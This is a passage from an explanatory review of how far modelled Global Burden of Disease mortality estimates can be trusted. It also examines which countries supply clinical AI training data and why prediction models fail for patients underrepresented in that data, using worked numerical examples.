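| Women and girls aged 15–29 | 61.2% higher |
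| Both sexes, aged 50 and over | 13.2% lower |

These are averages across the region's countries and the years 1950 to 2021. If the old estimate for a group of young women was 3 deaths per 1,000 a year, a 61.2% rise would make it 4.8. The rise is a revision to estimates of past deaths and does not mean that more young women had begun to die.

The Demographics Collaborators attribute the revisions to their new modelling approach. Earlier rounds used model life tables, which are standard patterns of how death rates vary with age. GBD 2021 drew its patterns from more than 10,000 life tables from real populations, but few of those populations were in places with sparse data. For adults, the researchers had used survey questions about siblings only to estimate the probability of dying between the ages of 15 and 60. They then used the model life tables to spread those deaths over the 45 years.

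Suppose surveys show that a quarter of women die between 15 and 60. Those deaths could be concentrated around age 25 or around age 55. If the standard age patterns come from countries where few young women die, the method assigns too many of the deaths to older ages. GBD 2023 instead used the ages at which respondents' brothers and sisters had died. For children aged 5 to 14, it used mothers' reports for the first time; earlier rounds had used only registration data.

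The new estimates are probably better for young people, since they use more direct evidence about those ages. But siblings' reports also contain errors. The researchers compared them with registration data, found that they gave death rates that were too low for people in their fifties, and did not use them for those ages. Most of the region has no complete register to check the new estimates against.

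Revisions of this size would matter a great deal to anyone using the estimates to adjust a prediction model. Suppose a developer had set a model's average risk for young women to match GBD 2021, so that it predicted 100 deaths in some population. With a revision of average size, the GBD 2023 estimate would be 161 deaths. The model's observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) would rise from 1.0 to 1.61, even though neither the model nor the patients had changed.

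### The case against modelled estimates, and the defence

People may mistake these estimates for counts, and the wording can encourage this. Naghavi and colleagues compare the "observed" mean age at death from each cause with an "expected" one, but the observed figure comes from GBD's own modelled deaths, which exist even where a country has reported no causes of death. They give the mean age at death from ischaemic heart disease, which causes heart attacks, as 61.2 years for women in South Sudan and 88.4 for women in Switzerland. They suggest that South Sudan would probably concentrate on prevention and early detection, while Switzerland might do more palliative care. This advice is sensible and might still hold if either figure were badly wrong. But both figures are given to one decimal place, with no sign that the evidence behind them is likely to be very different.

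The study publishes a 95% uncertainty interval with its estimates, and some intervals are very wide. For example, it estimates that tuberculosis resistant to several drugs, excluding the most resistant form, killed about 95,500 people without HIV in 2023, with an interval from about 29,000 to 224,000. The related complaint that the estimates hide their uncertainty is therefore only partly fair. It applies to tables and maps that give only the central figure.

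More seriously, the intervals may not account for a faulty method. GBD 2023 estimates that a 15-year-old woman in Nigeria has a 0.21 probability of dying before 60, with an interval from 0.19 to 0.23, or about 10% either way. Yet the latest revision of the method and data changed the estimates for women aged 15 to 29 in the region by an average of 61%. The two figures cover different ages and periods, so they are not directly comparable, but a revision that large is a strong reason to doubt that the intervals cover every source of error.

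Modelled figures might also weaken the incentive to keep records. A health ministry that can download its deaths by cause for free may see less reason to pay registrars or train doctors to certify deaths. This is plausible but difficult to test. Worldwide registration rose from 30.0% of deaths in the late 1970s to 59.8% in 2015–2019, and GBD's first estimates appeared in 1993, so the study did not stop progress, but registration might have risen faster without it. Naghavi and colleagues themselves call for better data collection, which would improve their estimates.

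The researchers' main defence is that, for causes with limited data, an estimate with appropriate uncertainty is better than no information. If donors relied on registered deaths alone, a country that registered 6% of its deaths would look far healthier than one that registered all of them, and its people could lose money for treatment because of its poor records. The researchers also publish their sources, computer code and quality ratings, and follow an international standard for reporting health estimates. The Disease and Injury and Risk Factor Collaborators add that using one framework for all diseases lets researchers compare them and follow progress over time, including the effects of cuts in aid.

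This defence is convincing for broad decisions, such as whether a country should spend more on treating high blood pressure, because a large error in the number of strokes may not change the answer. Prediction models need more precision. If a hospital gives a drug to everyone with a predicted risk of 10% or more, a 25% error in average risk can change which patients get it.

### Testing one model against another

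Using GBD estimates to build or test a prediction model is also circular, because the estimates are themselves model outputs. A developer who treats them as observations may only rediscover the assumptions used to produce them.

Suppose that 20 countries have no death records, and researchers estimate their stroke death rates as 150 per 100,000 minus 10 for every year of average schooling. Plotted against schooling, these estimates would form a perfect straight line whatever people in those countries had really died of, so the line would not be evidence that schooling protects against stroke. GBD's models are much more complex and use real data wherever they exist, so the pattern in their estimates would be weaker, but the models would still produce part of it.

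GBD analyses risk some circularity. The Demographics Collaborators use the Socio-demographic Index to help estimate death rates, then compare each country's life expectancy with the level expected from the same index. Where data are sparse, the estimate may lie close to the expected level partly because the index helped to produce it. Estimates can still differ widely from the expected level. In Somalia, women's estimated life expectancy in 2023 was 67.0 years, 12.5 years above the expected level. Naghavi and colleagues similarly examine how the mean age at death from each cause varies with the index, using deaths that they had scaled to the Demographics Collaborators' totals.

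Risk factors create another loop, because one of the covariates for total deaths is the estimated share due to risk factors such as high blood pressure. A place with more high blood pressure may therefore get a higher estimated death rate before anyone has counted its deaths. If a developer then used those estimates to confirm that blood pressure predicts death there, the test would be partly circular. The Demographics Collaborators say that their estimates and those of disease burden inform each other. They present this as a strength because it keeps the figures consistent, but it is a weakness for anyone who wants an independent check.

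Circularity can make a good prediction model look bad or a bad one look good. In the hypothetical country with 1,600 true stroke deaths and a scaled figure of 2,000, two models might give these results:

| Strokes predicted by the model | O/E using the scaled figure | True O/E |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Comparison with the estimate makes the model that correctly predicts 1,600 appear to underestimate risk, while the model that wrongly predicts 2,000 passes. A developer who adjusted the first model to match the estimate would introduce an error. A wrong model is most likely to pass when it shares inputs with the estimate. If both take the effect of blood pressure from the same foreign studies, for example, they can agree because they contain the same error.

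Developers could use even an accurate national estimate to check only a model's average predicted risk, not how well it ranks patients. They can reduce the danger of circularity by using the study's original sources instead of its estimates. GBD's online catalogue lists these sources, so developers can check whether a country's figure is based on deaths recorded there.

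## Which countries supply the data for clinical prediction models?

Developers train clinical prediction models on the records of individual patients, and a few countries supply most of these records. In *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities*, Celi, Cellini and colleagues (2022) used a language model to pick out 7,314 original clinical studies that used AI from the 2019 papers in PubMed, a public index of medical research. The United States supplied 40.8% of the databases, followed by China with 13.7%, the UK with 6.7% and Germany with 5.7%.

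These percentages come from a sample of 600 of the papers, which reviewers read in two random sets of 300. They could identify the country for 505. The US share was 49% in one set and 33% in the other, a bigger difference than chance would normally produce, so the overall figure of 40.8% is rough. Still, the US led by a wide margin in both sets. Two of the 505 papers used data from Africa, one from Zambia and one from South Africa. About 40% of the papers were in radiology, so many of the models interpret scans and do not use predictors such as age or blood pressure.

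### Newer counts

Later reviews mostly cover narrower fields. Some count datasets and others count studies or countries, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (Ong, Taribagil and colleagues, 2025) examined 36 products that analyse images of the eye, mostly to detect damage from diabetes. All had approval for sale in Europe, Australia or the US. Seven had no published test. Published studies had tested the other 29 on 192 datasets, 48 (25%) of them from LMICs. These are validation datasets, so they do not show whose images the products were trained on. The same data can also count more than once. For example, two versions of Messidor, a public collection of retinal photographs, account for eight of the 192.

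*State of abdominal CT datasets* (Danaei, Dehghanian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 public collections of abdominal scans, which developers use mainly to train software to outline organs and tumours. About 75% of the collections came from North America and Europe, and none came from sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia. Another 22% came from countries classed as "non-Western", but that group includes high-income Chile and Taiwan, so the figure is not the LMIC share. Among the collections from a single country, five came from China, one came from Turkey, and none came from any other LMIC.

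The 45 collections hold 47,049 scans, but only 23,746 are original, because newer collections often copy older ones. A developer who trains a model on one collection and tests it on another may therefore be testing it on some of the same patients.

*Whose Data, Whose Benefit* (2026) covers 48 studies of AI models that predict complications of surgery, with nearly 7 million patients in 25 countries. It lists 22 of the countries as high-income, two as upper-middle-income and one as "LMIC", apparently meaning lower-middle-income. These figures count countries, so they do not show each group's share of studies or patients.

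In *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data*, Shahzad, Khan and colleagues (2026) found 48 studies of models that predict whether fertility treatment will lead to a live birth. Of these, 26 came from China, six from the UK and 16 from 13 other countries, none of them in Africa. The number of studies can overstate the variety of the data, because five of the six UK studies, and probably the sixth, used the same national register of fertility treatment.

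The pattern is similar for more urgent problems. *Artificial Intelligence for Neonatal and Perinatal Mortality Prevention* found that 69.6% of the studies it reviewed used European or North American data. Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa together supplied fewer than 15% of the training datasets, although sub-Saharan Africa has the world's highest newborn death rate. *Artificial intelligence based predictive models for early sepsis detection* found 37 studies of intensive-care patients. China supplied the most, followed by the US, and Egypt was the only African country, with one study. In 171 studies of models already in clinical use, *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* found no patient group from a low-income country.

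Part of the gap may come from how reviewers search for studies. Otokiti, Shih and Williams (2025), in *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, reviewed 390 clinical AI studies across medicine. India and Pakistan together supplied 2% of the models, and Africa does not appear as a category. They acknowledge that their sample underrepresents Africa and the Middle East. Such a review could easily miss a model described only in a local journal or a ministry report. But reviews with different searches and subjects also find a shortage of African data, so missed papers are unlikely to explain most of it.

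### Counting China separately

China alone can make an LMIC total look reasonably large. The table sorts the data from three of the reviews by current World Bank income group. Each percentage is a share of everything the review counted.

| Review | What it counts | All LMICs | LMICs except China | Low and lower-middle income only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celi and colleagues | 505 papers | 19% | 5% | 2% |
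| Ong and colleagues | 192 validation datasets | 25% | 11% | 8–11% |
| Shahzad and colleagues | 48 studies | 60% | 6% | 2% |

The first row excludes four papers that Celi and colleagues attribute to North Korea, probably meaning South Korea. The second row gives a range because six datasets come from countries not named in the review's main text.

Most studies of models that predict live birth come from LMICs, but 26 of those are from China and only three are from elsewhere, one each from India, Indonesia and Iran. India is the only lower-middle-income country among the four, and no study came from a low-income country.

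The eye-image products have the best coverage of the poorer countries, almost entirely because of India. Of the 48 LMIC datasets, 27 came from China, 15 from India, and six from the more than 120 other LMICs.

These totals could soon change even if the studies stay the same. China's national income per person was $14,230 in 2025, according to Human Progress' *China Nearly Enters the World Bank's High-Income Group*. That is $145 below the high-income threshold. If China crosses it, the LMIC share of live-birth studies will fall from 60% to 6%. Reporting China separately would help reviewers follow progress over time despite this change.

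### Why the same countries keep supplying the data

Celi and colleagues point to unequal access to electronic health records and computing power. A hospital that keeps coded digital records produces training data as a by-product of ordinary care, without staff having to copy it from paper files.

Data sharing widens the gap between countries. MIMIC, one of the best-known hospital databases, contains records from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Researchers elsewhere can use it after obtaining credentials and signing a data use agreement. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), for example, combined 34,495 intensive-care stays from MIMIC with records from two hospital systems in Chicago. For a researcher with no budget, applying for MIMIC is much easier than digitising a local hospital's files, even if the model is meant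 to help local patients.

Large databases attract more work. *From PhysioNet to foundation models* describes a "gold rush" in research on heart tracings after faster computers and new methods became available alongside databases of up to millions of recordings.

Researchers may often use data from patients in other countries. In the 2019 review, only 18.4% of authors worked in the US, which supplied 40.8% of the databases, while 24.0% worked in China, which supplied 13.7%. The comparison is rough because papers with many authors count for more and the database figures come from a sample. Open databases cannot fully explain this pattern. Otokiti and colleagues found that only 16% of the models in their review used openly accessible data, so most developers must have had a private source, such as their own hospital.

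Places with large research hospitals supply a disproportionate share of the data, even within rich countries. Otokiti and colleagues cite earlier work showing that 70–90% of the patient groups used to train American clinical models came from New York, California and Massachusetts. Most American states are therefore poorly represented too, though their hospitals share a national health system with those that supplied the data.

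Many models also require data on what happened to patients after they went home. Such data are unusually easy to obtain in Denmark, where every resident has a personal identification number. Researchers can use this number to link hospital admissions since 1977 with causes of death since 1970.

Suppose a hospital wants to know which of 5,000 former patients died within a year. A Danish researcher can match patients' identification numbers to death records by computer. In a country without such a system, staff may have to phone or visit every family. At half an hour per patient, this would take 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. Some families will have moved or changed their phone number. If the patients whose families can't be reached were more likely to have died, the dataset will understate the risk of death.

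Biobanks, which collect health data and biological samples from many volunteers, solve this problem by arranging the links in advance. UK Biobank recruited about 500,000 people between 2006 and 2010 and has since added data from their family doctors, hospital admissions and the cancer and death registers. A country without good registers could still recruit volunteers, but it would have to build a system for tracking their health.

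Research funding probably reinforces all of these advantages, though its effect is harder to measure. Following half a million people for two decades requires a funder willing to pay long before most of the results arrive. Low-income countries already rely on foreign donors for most of their household surveys, which are much smaller. Manufacturers funded or helped write 81 of the 131 studies of eye-image products, and a company seeking approval in Europe has a reason to test its product on European patients.

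### Models trained on millions of records

The newest models treat a patient's whole medical history as a sequence of events, such as diagnoses and prescriptions, and learn to predict the next event, much as a language model predicts the next word. A single model can then estimate the risk of many diseases. Training one requires very large collections of digital records, which favours countries that already have them.

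*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model that estimates when a person might develop any of more than 1,000 diseases. The researchers trained it on data from 402,799 UK Biobank participants and tested it, without any adjustment, on data from 1.93 million people in Denmark. The average AUC was 0.67 in Denmark, compared with 0.69 in a test on later UK Biobank records.

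Shmatko and colleagues conclude that such models are "largely applicable across national healthcare systems". Their evidence supports this for two rich northern European countries with good records, but not for health systems in general. They also made the Danish data more like the British data by choosing people of similar ages and removing diagnosis codes that UK Biobank did not contain. These steps were reasonable, since the model could not have used unfamiliar codes, but they made the test easier. AUC also does not measure whether the predicted risks were too high or too low for Danes.

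UK Biobank is not fully representative even of Britain. Its participants are more often white than the general population, and on average richer and better educated. People also had to survive to middle age to join, so the data include none of the deaths at younger ages that a model would need to predict in many LMICs.

Waxler, Blazek and colleagues (2025) used far more data in *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*. They trained Comet, a model from the American medical software company Epic, on the records of 118 million patients in Cosmos, a database that pools data from 310 health systems using Epic's software. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic unveils AI solutions for clinicians, patients and RCM* reports that Cosmos covers four countries, and the members that Epic features on its website are American.

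All the patients attended health systems that could afford the same commercial software. Waxler and colleagues describe the patients as extremely diverse, which may be true of their illnesses and backgrounds. The researchers tested Comet on 78 tasks using other patients from Cosmos, so the tests didn't show how it would perform outside that network. Comet generally matched or beat models built for a single task, though not for patients being treated for high cholesterol.

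More recent models have similar origins. *SurvivEHR* was trained on the family-doctor records of a large part of the UK population. *Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (2026) used the records of about 75 million patients from TriNetX, an American health-data company. *Toward Scalable Early Cancer Detection* evaluated two existing American designs, CEHR-GPT from Columbia University and MOTOR from Stanford. MOTOR had been trained on a different data source, so the researchers had to retrain it from scratch before using it on Columbia's patients.

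| Model | Source of training patients | Source of test patients |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-2M | UK Biobank | UK Biobank; Danish national registers |
| Comet | Epic's Cosmos database | Other patients in Cosmos |
| *Explainable Transformer Models* | About half of the TriNetX collection | The other half; 6,739 patients at Stanford |
| *Federated generative event models* | Three hospital systems in Chicago and Boston | Other patients at the same three |
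| CEHR-GPT and MOTOR, as retrained | 2.6 million patients at Columbia; 255,000 in All of Us, a US research programme | Other patients from the same two sources |

Epic is turning its work on Cosmos into a product called Curiosity, which forecasts outcomes such as stroke and hospital readmission. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* reports that 20 healthcare organisations are working to validate Curiosity and that it will be available to any organisation that contributes to Cosmos. Epic's *About Cosmos* says that organisations cannot buy access to the data. A hospital in Malawi that does not use Epic's software therefore has no obvious way to test Curiosity on its own patients.

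Larger models may also widen the gap between countries. Waxler and colleagues found that Comet's predictions improved consistently with a larger model and more training data. If this continues, it will become harder for a country with 50,000 digital records to build a model that competes with one trained on 118 million. *SurvivEHR* raises the more hopeful possibility that a model trained on a large population could support new prediction models in places with little data. Its training data came from the UK, where family doctors' records can cover decades of a patient's life.

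## Why does a model go wrong for patients its training data left out?

Statisticians write a model's predictors as *x* and its outcome as *y*, and they describe a population with three quantities:

- P(*x*), how common each combination of predictors is;
- P(*y*), how common the outcome is;
- P(*y*|*x*), the risk of the outcome among patients with a given combination of predictors.

For the pneumonia score, the share of patients with each number of points, the overall death rate, and the death rate at each number of points can each change between training and use. Ploddi, Sperrin and colleagues (2024), in *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, call a change in any of these "data distribution shift".

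A trained model is a fixed estimate of P(*y*|*x*), so its predicted risks are wrong wherever the real P(*y*|*x*) differs from that estimate. P(*y*) is the average of P(*y*|*x*) over all patients, so a change in the mix of patients or in their risks usually changes P(*y*) too.

| What differs in the new place | What changes | Discrimination | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of patients | P(*x*) | Usually changes | Can hold |
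| Frequency of the disease to be diagnosed | P(*y*) | Can hold | Fails |
| Treatment, co-infection or late arrival | P(*y* given *x*) | May fall | Fails |
| A predictor that staff do not measure | Recorded *x* | Falls | Usually fails |
| How staff define or record the outcome | Recorded *y* | May seem to change | May look wrong when it is right, or right when it is wrong |

### A different mix of patients

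*Hospital burden of critical illness across global settings* (Schell, Kayambankadzanja and colleagues, 2025) examined adult inpatients in eight hospitals in Malawi, Sri Lanka and Sweden. Patients counted as critically ill if they had at least one danger sign, such as very low blood pressure. The median age of the critically ill was 38 in Malawi and 76 in Sweden. More than three-quarters of the critically ill patients in Sweden would get the pneumonia score's point for being 65 or older, but fewer than a quarter of those in Malawi would.

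Suppose a hospital with young patients admits 1,000 people with pneumonia, 700 with no points and 300 with one, and they die at exactly the predicted rates of 2% and 8%. The O/E is 1.0, as at Hospital A, but the AUC is 0.67 instead of 0.81 because the patients are more alike, which makes them harder to rank.

Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves a general version of this result. When the predictors help cause the outcome, as in many prognostic models, a change in P(*x*) alone leaves a perfectly calibrated model perfectly calibrated but generally changes its discrimination. Van Amsterdam checked the theory on 1,170 external validations of heart-disease models. The change in AUC between the original study and the external validation had about eight times the variance for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This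 fits the theory, but only 16 validations were of diagnostic models, and the data included no measure of calibration.

The proof requires the training data to cover every kind of patient in the new place. Without that coverage, a model can perform poorly. In *Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets*, Lu, Li and Evans (2025) trained simple models to detect dengue from age, white blood cell count and platelet count, using five datasets from Vietnam, Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand and Malaysia. A model trained on Thai children had an AUC of 0.82 on similar children but only 0.55 on Indonesian patients aged 1 to 98. Limiting the Indonesian test to patients under 16 raised the AUC. In these models, each year of age shifts the odds of dengue by the same proportion, so they extended a pattern from childhood to people of 80. Leaving out an age group was not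 always harmful, though, since a model trained on Malaysian adults still worked well on Vietnamese and Thai children.

Calibration also depends on what the model omits. *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models* argues that researchers should expect P(*y*|*x*) to change along with P(*x*), because an unmeasured factor can influence both. HIV could be such a factor for the pneumonia score. Suppose patients with one point have an 8% risk of death without HIV and a 24% risk with it. Where 1% of these patients have HIV, 8.2% die, which is very close to the prediction. Where 25% have it, 12% die.

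### A different frequency of disease

In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the signs that the model uses. Dengue, for example, lowers the platelet count wherever the patient lives. If a disease produces the same signs but is more common than in the training data, the model still discriminates as well as before, but it is poorly calibrated because it underestimates patients' risk.

The share of patients with dengue ranged from 16% in the Philippine data to 61% in the Thai data. These figures partly reflect whom each study enrolled. The Thai researchers recruited feverish children, while the Philippine researchers recruited patients of all ages with suspected bloodstream infections. If only the frequency differs, the correct probability follows from Bayes' rule:

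New odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the new population ÷ odds of disease in the training data)

If the Thai model gives a patient a 50% probability of dengue, correcting for the frequency of dengue in the Philippine data lowers that probability to about 11%. Lu and colleagues found that this correction improved the predictions in 20 of 28 pairs of training and test data. It did not help in the other eight, so something besides frequency must have mattered there.

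Few diagnostic models meet the theory's conditions exactly. Many include predictors, such as age, that the disease does not cause. Van Amsterdam also notes that reviews have found that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence. One likely reason is that disease is more advanced in places where it is more common, and advanced disease is easier to detect.

### The same findings, a different risk

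A change in P(*y*|*x*) means that patients with the same model inputs have different risks in different places. Differences in treatment are an obvious cause. *The African Critical Illness Outcomes Study*, which covered 180 hospitals in 22 African countries or territories in late 2023, found that 48.4% of critically ill patients with respiratory failure were receiving oxygen. A low oxygen reading predicts death less strongly in a hospital where every such patient gets oxygen than in one where about half do not.

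In the three-country study, critically ill patients died at similar rates in Malawi (20.6%) and Sweden (17.7%), although the Malawians were typically half as old. After Schell and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and danger signs, the odds of death were 6.8 times as high in Malawi as in Sri Lanka, and 2.4 times as high in Sweden. Malawian patients therefore had almost three times the odds of death of Swedish patients of the same age and sex with the same danger signs. A model built from those three predictors in Sweden would underestimate deaths in Malawi. The size of the gap is uncertain because the study recorded only eight deaths in Sri Lanka. The adjustment also left out other differences between patients, such as do-not-resuscitate orders, which 41% of the critically ill had in Sweden and 1% had in Malawi.

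Late arrival at hospital can have a similar effect. In *Factors related to mortality in patients with acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS)*, Dao, Luong and colleagues (2025) reviewed 353 adults with this severe form of lung failure at a central hospital in Hanoi. Local hospitals had transferred 89.5% of them. Most had received ventilation before the transfer, but only 41 of the 160 patients with records had it during the journey. Of all the patients, 61.5% died, compared with about 40% in an international study that the researchers cite. The Hanoi hospital takes patients whom others cannot treat, so the difference does not measure the harm done by delay or transport. But a model that uses only the oxygen level on arrival would give the same risk to two patients with the same level, even if one fell ill that morning and the other had been deteriorating for days.

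A model can still rank patients well if every patient's risk changes by the same proportion, as at Hospital B. Discrimination gets worse when risk changes more for some patients than for others, which is common with co-infection and earlier illness.

Tuberculosis leaves scars that can look like active disease on a chest X-ray. In *Evaluating InferVision's Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia*, Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues (2025) set a threshold at which the software caught about 90% of cases. Among people without active tuberculosis, it cleared 45.9% of those who had never had the disease but only 18.9% of those who had had it before. The AUC was 0.71 for people with previous tuberculosis and 0.81 overall.

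When a patient has advanced HIV, a chest X-ray may look almost normal despite tuberculosis. Ruano Camps, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening*, studied 238 patients with advanced HIV in Maputo, Mozambique. At the manufacturer's default threshold, the detection software missed 58 of the 116 patients whom doctors diagnosed with tuberculosis. Laboratory tests confirmed only 24 of the 116 diagnoses, so some of the missed patients may not have had the disease. The effect of HIV also depends on the software. According to *Current and Emerging Diagnostic Approaches for Tuberculosis in People Living with HIV*, one study found that HIV lowered the sensitivity of two programs by about 13 percentage points but made no significant difference to a third.

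Several of these changes usually happen together, and researchers cannot separate them from the AUC alone. For example, *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission* found an average AUC of 0.84 for one covid-19 model in LMICs, with an expected range of 0.59 to 0.95 in a new setting.

### Predictors that staff do not measure

A hospital without a working blood pressure monitor can calculate the pneumonia score by treating every missing reading as normal. At Hospital A, this would move all 100 patients with three points down to two. The score would then predict 20 deaths among them instead of the 40 that occur. Discrimination would also fall, because these patients would have the same score as others at lower risk.

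Schell and colleagues also counted missing vital signs as normal, but this was harmless because only 0.3% of readings were missing. They had sent trained teams with tested equipment. In routine care, more readings are likely to be missing, possibly most of all on the busiest wards.

Developers can avoid the problem of missing predictors by using only those that every hospital records. Lu and colleagues had five dengue datasets with 21 to 284 variables each, and they built their main models from the three variables that they needed and that all five datasets included. Larger models generally did no better, and some that used up to 11 predictors from the Vietnamese data ranked patients worse than chance in the Philippines or Malaysia. For other diseases, the most informative test may be one that poorer hospitals cannot afford, and leaving it out would reduce accuracy more.

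### Outcomes that hospitals record differently

Two hospitals with the same true death rate can report different rates if patients at one of them go home to die. *Association between primary infection source and in-hospital mortality among adults* counted 241 deaths among patients with bloodstream infections. Only 69 were recorded in hospital, and the other 172 were patients whose families took them home when doctors judged death to be imminent. If only the deaths in hospital had been counted, a model that correctly predicted 241 deaths would have had an observed-to-expected ratio (O/E) of 0.29.

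In *Prognostic performance of the Rapid Emergency Medicine Score (REMS)*, Ha, Dang and colleagues (2015) encountered the same custom in Vietnam and phoned relatives to ask about deaths at home.

A hospital can also record deaths less completely for some groups of patients than for others. *Distinct characteristics on mixed infection of SARS-CoV-2 variants and other respiratory pathogens* reports that families in central China, especially rural ones, usually take dying patients home, which leaves the hospital's death records unclear. Suppose that 100 villagers and 100 city patients have the same pneumonia score and 20 in each group die, but 12 of the dying villagers go home first. The hospital records a death rate of 8% for villagers and 20% for city patients. A model trained on these records that includes place of residence would predict a lower risk of death for villagers, although their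 true risk is the same. It would still appear well calibrated when tested on records from the same hospital, because those records miss the same kind of deaths.

### Why small groups count for little in pooled training

Developers often combine data from many countries and choose the model with the lowest average error over all patients, so each country counts in proportion to its number of patients. If a country supplies 2.6% of patients, cutting its average error by 0.20 lowers the overall average by only 0.026 × 0.20 = 0.0052. An increase of about 0.0053 in the average error for all other patients would cancel that gain, so training can select a model that is much less accurate in that country for a slight improvement elsewhere.

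Pooled training harms a small group when its P(*y*|*x*), the risk at given predictor values, differs from that of other patients and no predictor in the model captures the difference. Suppose 1,000 patients have the same predictor values and 26 of them come from an underrepresented country. If the risk is 20% in that country and 10% elsewhere, a model trained on the pooled data predicts a risk of about 10.3% for everyone. The ratio of observed to expected events (O/E) in that country is then 1.9, hardly better than the 2.0 from a model trained without its patients.

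An estimate from the country's own 26 patients would be right on average, but chance would typically put it off by about 8 percentage points. The pooled estimate is off by almost 10 points, so it is only slightly worse. If the country's true risk were 12%, the pooled estimate would be only 2 points too low, while an estimate from 26 patients would typically be off by 6. Pooling therefore helps a small group when its patients are similar enough to the others, and becomes harmful as the difference in risk grows or the group gains enough data of its own.

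Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, found that leaving a group out of training data sometimes, but not always, made medical imaging models less accurate for that group. They varied a group's share of the data in a later stage of training from 0% to 100% while keeping the total constant. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older people whether or not this stage included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the researchers left that source out. A group's share mattered more when the model represented that group's images differently from everyone else's. The usual explanations, such as how rare a group had been in earlier training, did not reliably predict which groups would benefit from a larger share. These experiments compared ages, sexes and image sources, so they offer only indirect evidence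 about countries.

### People who never reach care

A clinical database leaves out people who never reached a clinic, so risks estimated from it may differ from the risks among all people with the same characteristics. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 people who need a hospital bed, but 800 get one in the district with a hospital and only 200 in the district a day's journey away. A model trained on admissions would predict four times as much need in the first district.

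The best-known example comes from the United States, where Obermeyer and colleagues examined a system that used the cost of care as a measure of need. Care for Black patients had cost less than care for equally ill white patients, so the system selected too few Black patients for extra help.

A similar problem affects models that predict what happens after discharge. *Assessing the validity of post-discharge readmission and mortality as a composite outcome* followed 6,040 newborns in Uganda for six weeks, during which 35 died and 241 returned to hospital. Researchers often combine the two outcomes when deaths are few. But 125 of the 206 predictors were associated with a higher risk of one outcome and a lower risk of the other, possibly because some families could not afford to return. A model trained on the combined outcome would mostly predict readmission, and could rate a baby as low risk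 because its family was poor. Some of these opposite associations are probably due to chance, since only 35 babies died.

Even people who are screened may have no recorded outcome. In the Ugandan tuberculosis programme described in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, staff asked for a sputum sample only when the software scored the X-ray above 0.1. Nobody knows how many people below that score had the disease, so a test on the confirmed cases alone would overstate the software's sensitivity.

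### The study of older adults in India

In *Correcting historical bias in machine learning predictions of healthcare utilization in India*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how much unequal access to care distorts predictions, using a national survey of 55,698 people aged 45 and over. In the poorest fifth, 12.0% reported unmet need for care, compared with 5.6% in the richest. The researchers trained one model on everyone and another without the 4,421 people who reported unmet need, then compared the predictions.

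| Predicted use of care in a year | Trained on everyone | Trained without people reporting unmet need | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient visits, all | 137,488 | 149,746 | +8.9% |
| Outpatient visits, poorer group | 46,390 | 51,682 | +11.4% |
| Hospital admissions, all | 4,690 | 5,140 | +9.6% |
| Hospital admissions, poorer group | 1,420 | 1,820 | +28.2% |

The poorer group is the two-fifths of respondents with the lowest household spending. The design cannot show that the differences are care that people needed and did not get. The researchers classed a need as unmet only if the person had seen no health worker at all and gave a reason other than not having been ill, so everyone they excluded for unmet need had no visits. Dividing the same total of about 137,300 visits among 51,277 people instead of 55,698 raises the average by 8.6%. This accounts for almost all of the 8.9% difference,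 which would be about the same whether the excluded people had needed one visit each or twenty.

The same arithmetic accounts for an increase of about 11.6% in the poorer group, which is only part of the 28.2% rise in admissions. The rest comes from how the second model divided admissions between the richer and poorer groups. It predicted 1,820 admissions for the poorer group, which had 1,279, and 3,308 for the richer group, which had 3,424. That division may reflect a poor fit to the data rather than hidden need.

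The definition also misses much unmet need. A woman who saw a doctor once but could not afford the operation counts as having her need met. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown the second model to be more accurate or fairer. Their study is good evidence that access is unequal and that predictions depend on who is in the training data. Measuring need, however, would require information about illness that does not depend on having seen a doctor.

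### Why more local data may not be enough

Collecting more data from a neglected group helps when the only problem was that the group was missing, but adding data can also make a model less accurate for some patients. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested the effect of adding data in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, using records from 12 American hospitals. They trained models on 1,000 intensive-care records from one hospital, then added 1,000 from the same hospital or another. At one hospital, additional data from any source raised overall accuracy but almost always lowered it for patients whose ethnicity was recorded as "other".

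Increasing the number or share of a group's patients in the training data did not reliably improve accuracy for that group, and neither did choosing hospitals with similar patients. Accuracy for a group was lowest where the predicted outcome rate was furthest from the actual rate. Tan and colleagues conclude that differences in outcome rates are a main obstacle to fixing a model with extra data.

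Local records can correct that mismatch only if they show how common the outcome really is. In the hospital where dying villagers go home, 20% of villagers die, but only 8% are recorded as deaths. A developer with 100 villagers' records would estimate the death rate as 8%, give or take about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 records, the estimate would still be 8%, give or take about half a point.

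## How accurate are existing models when tested in low- and middle-income countries?

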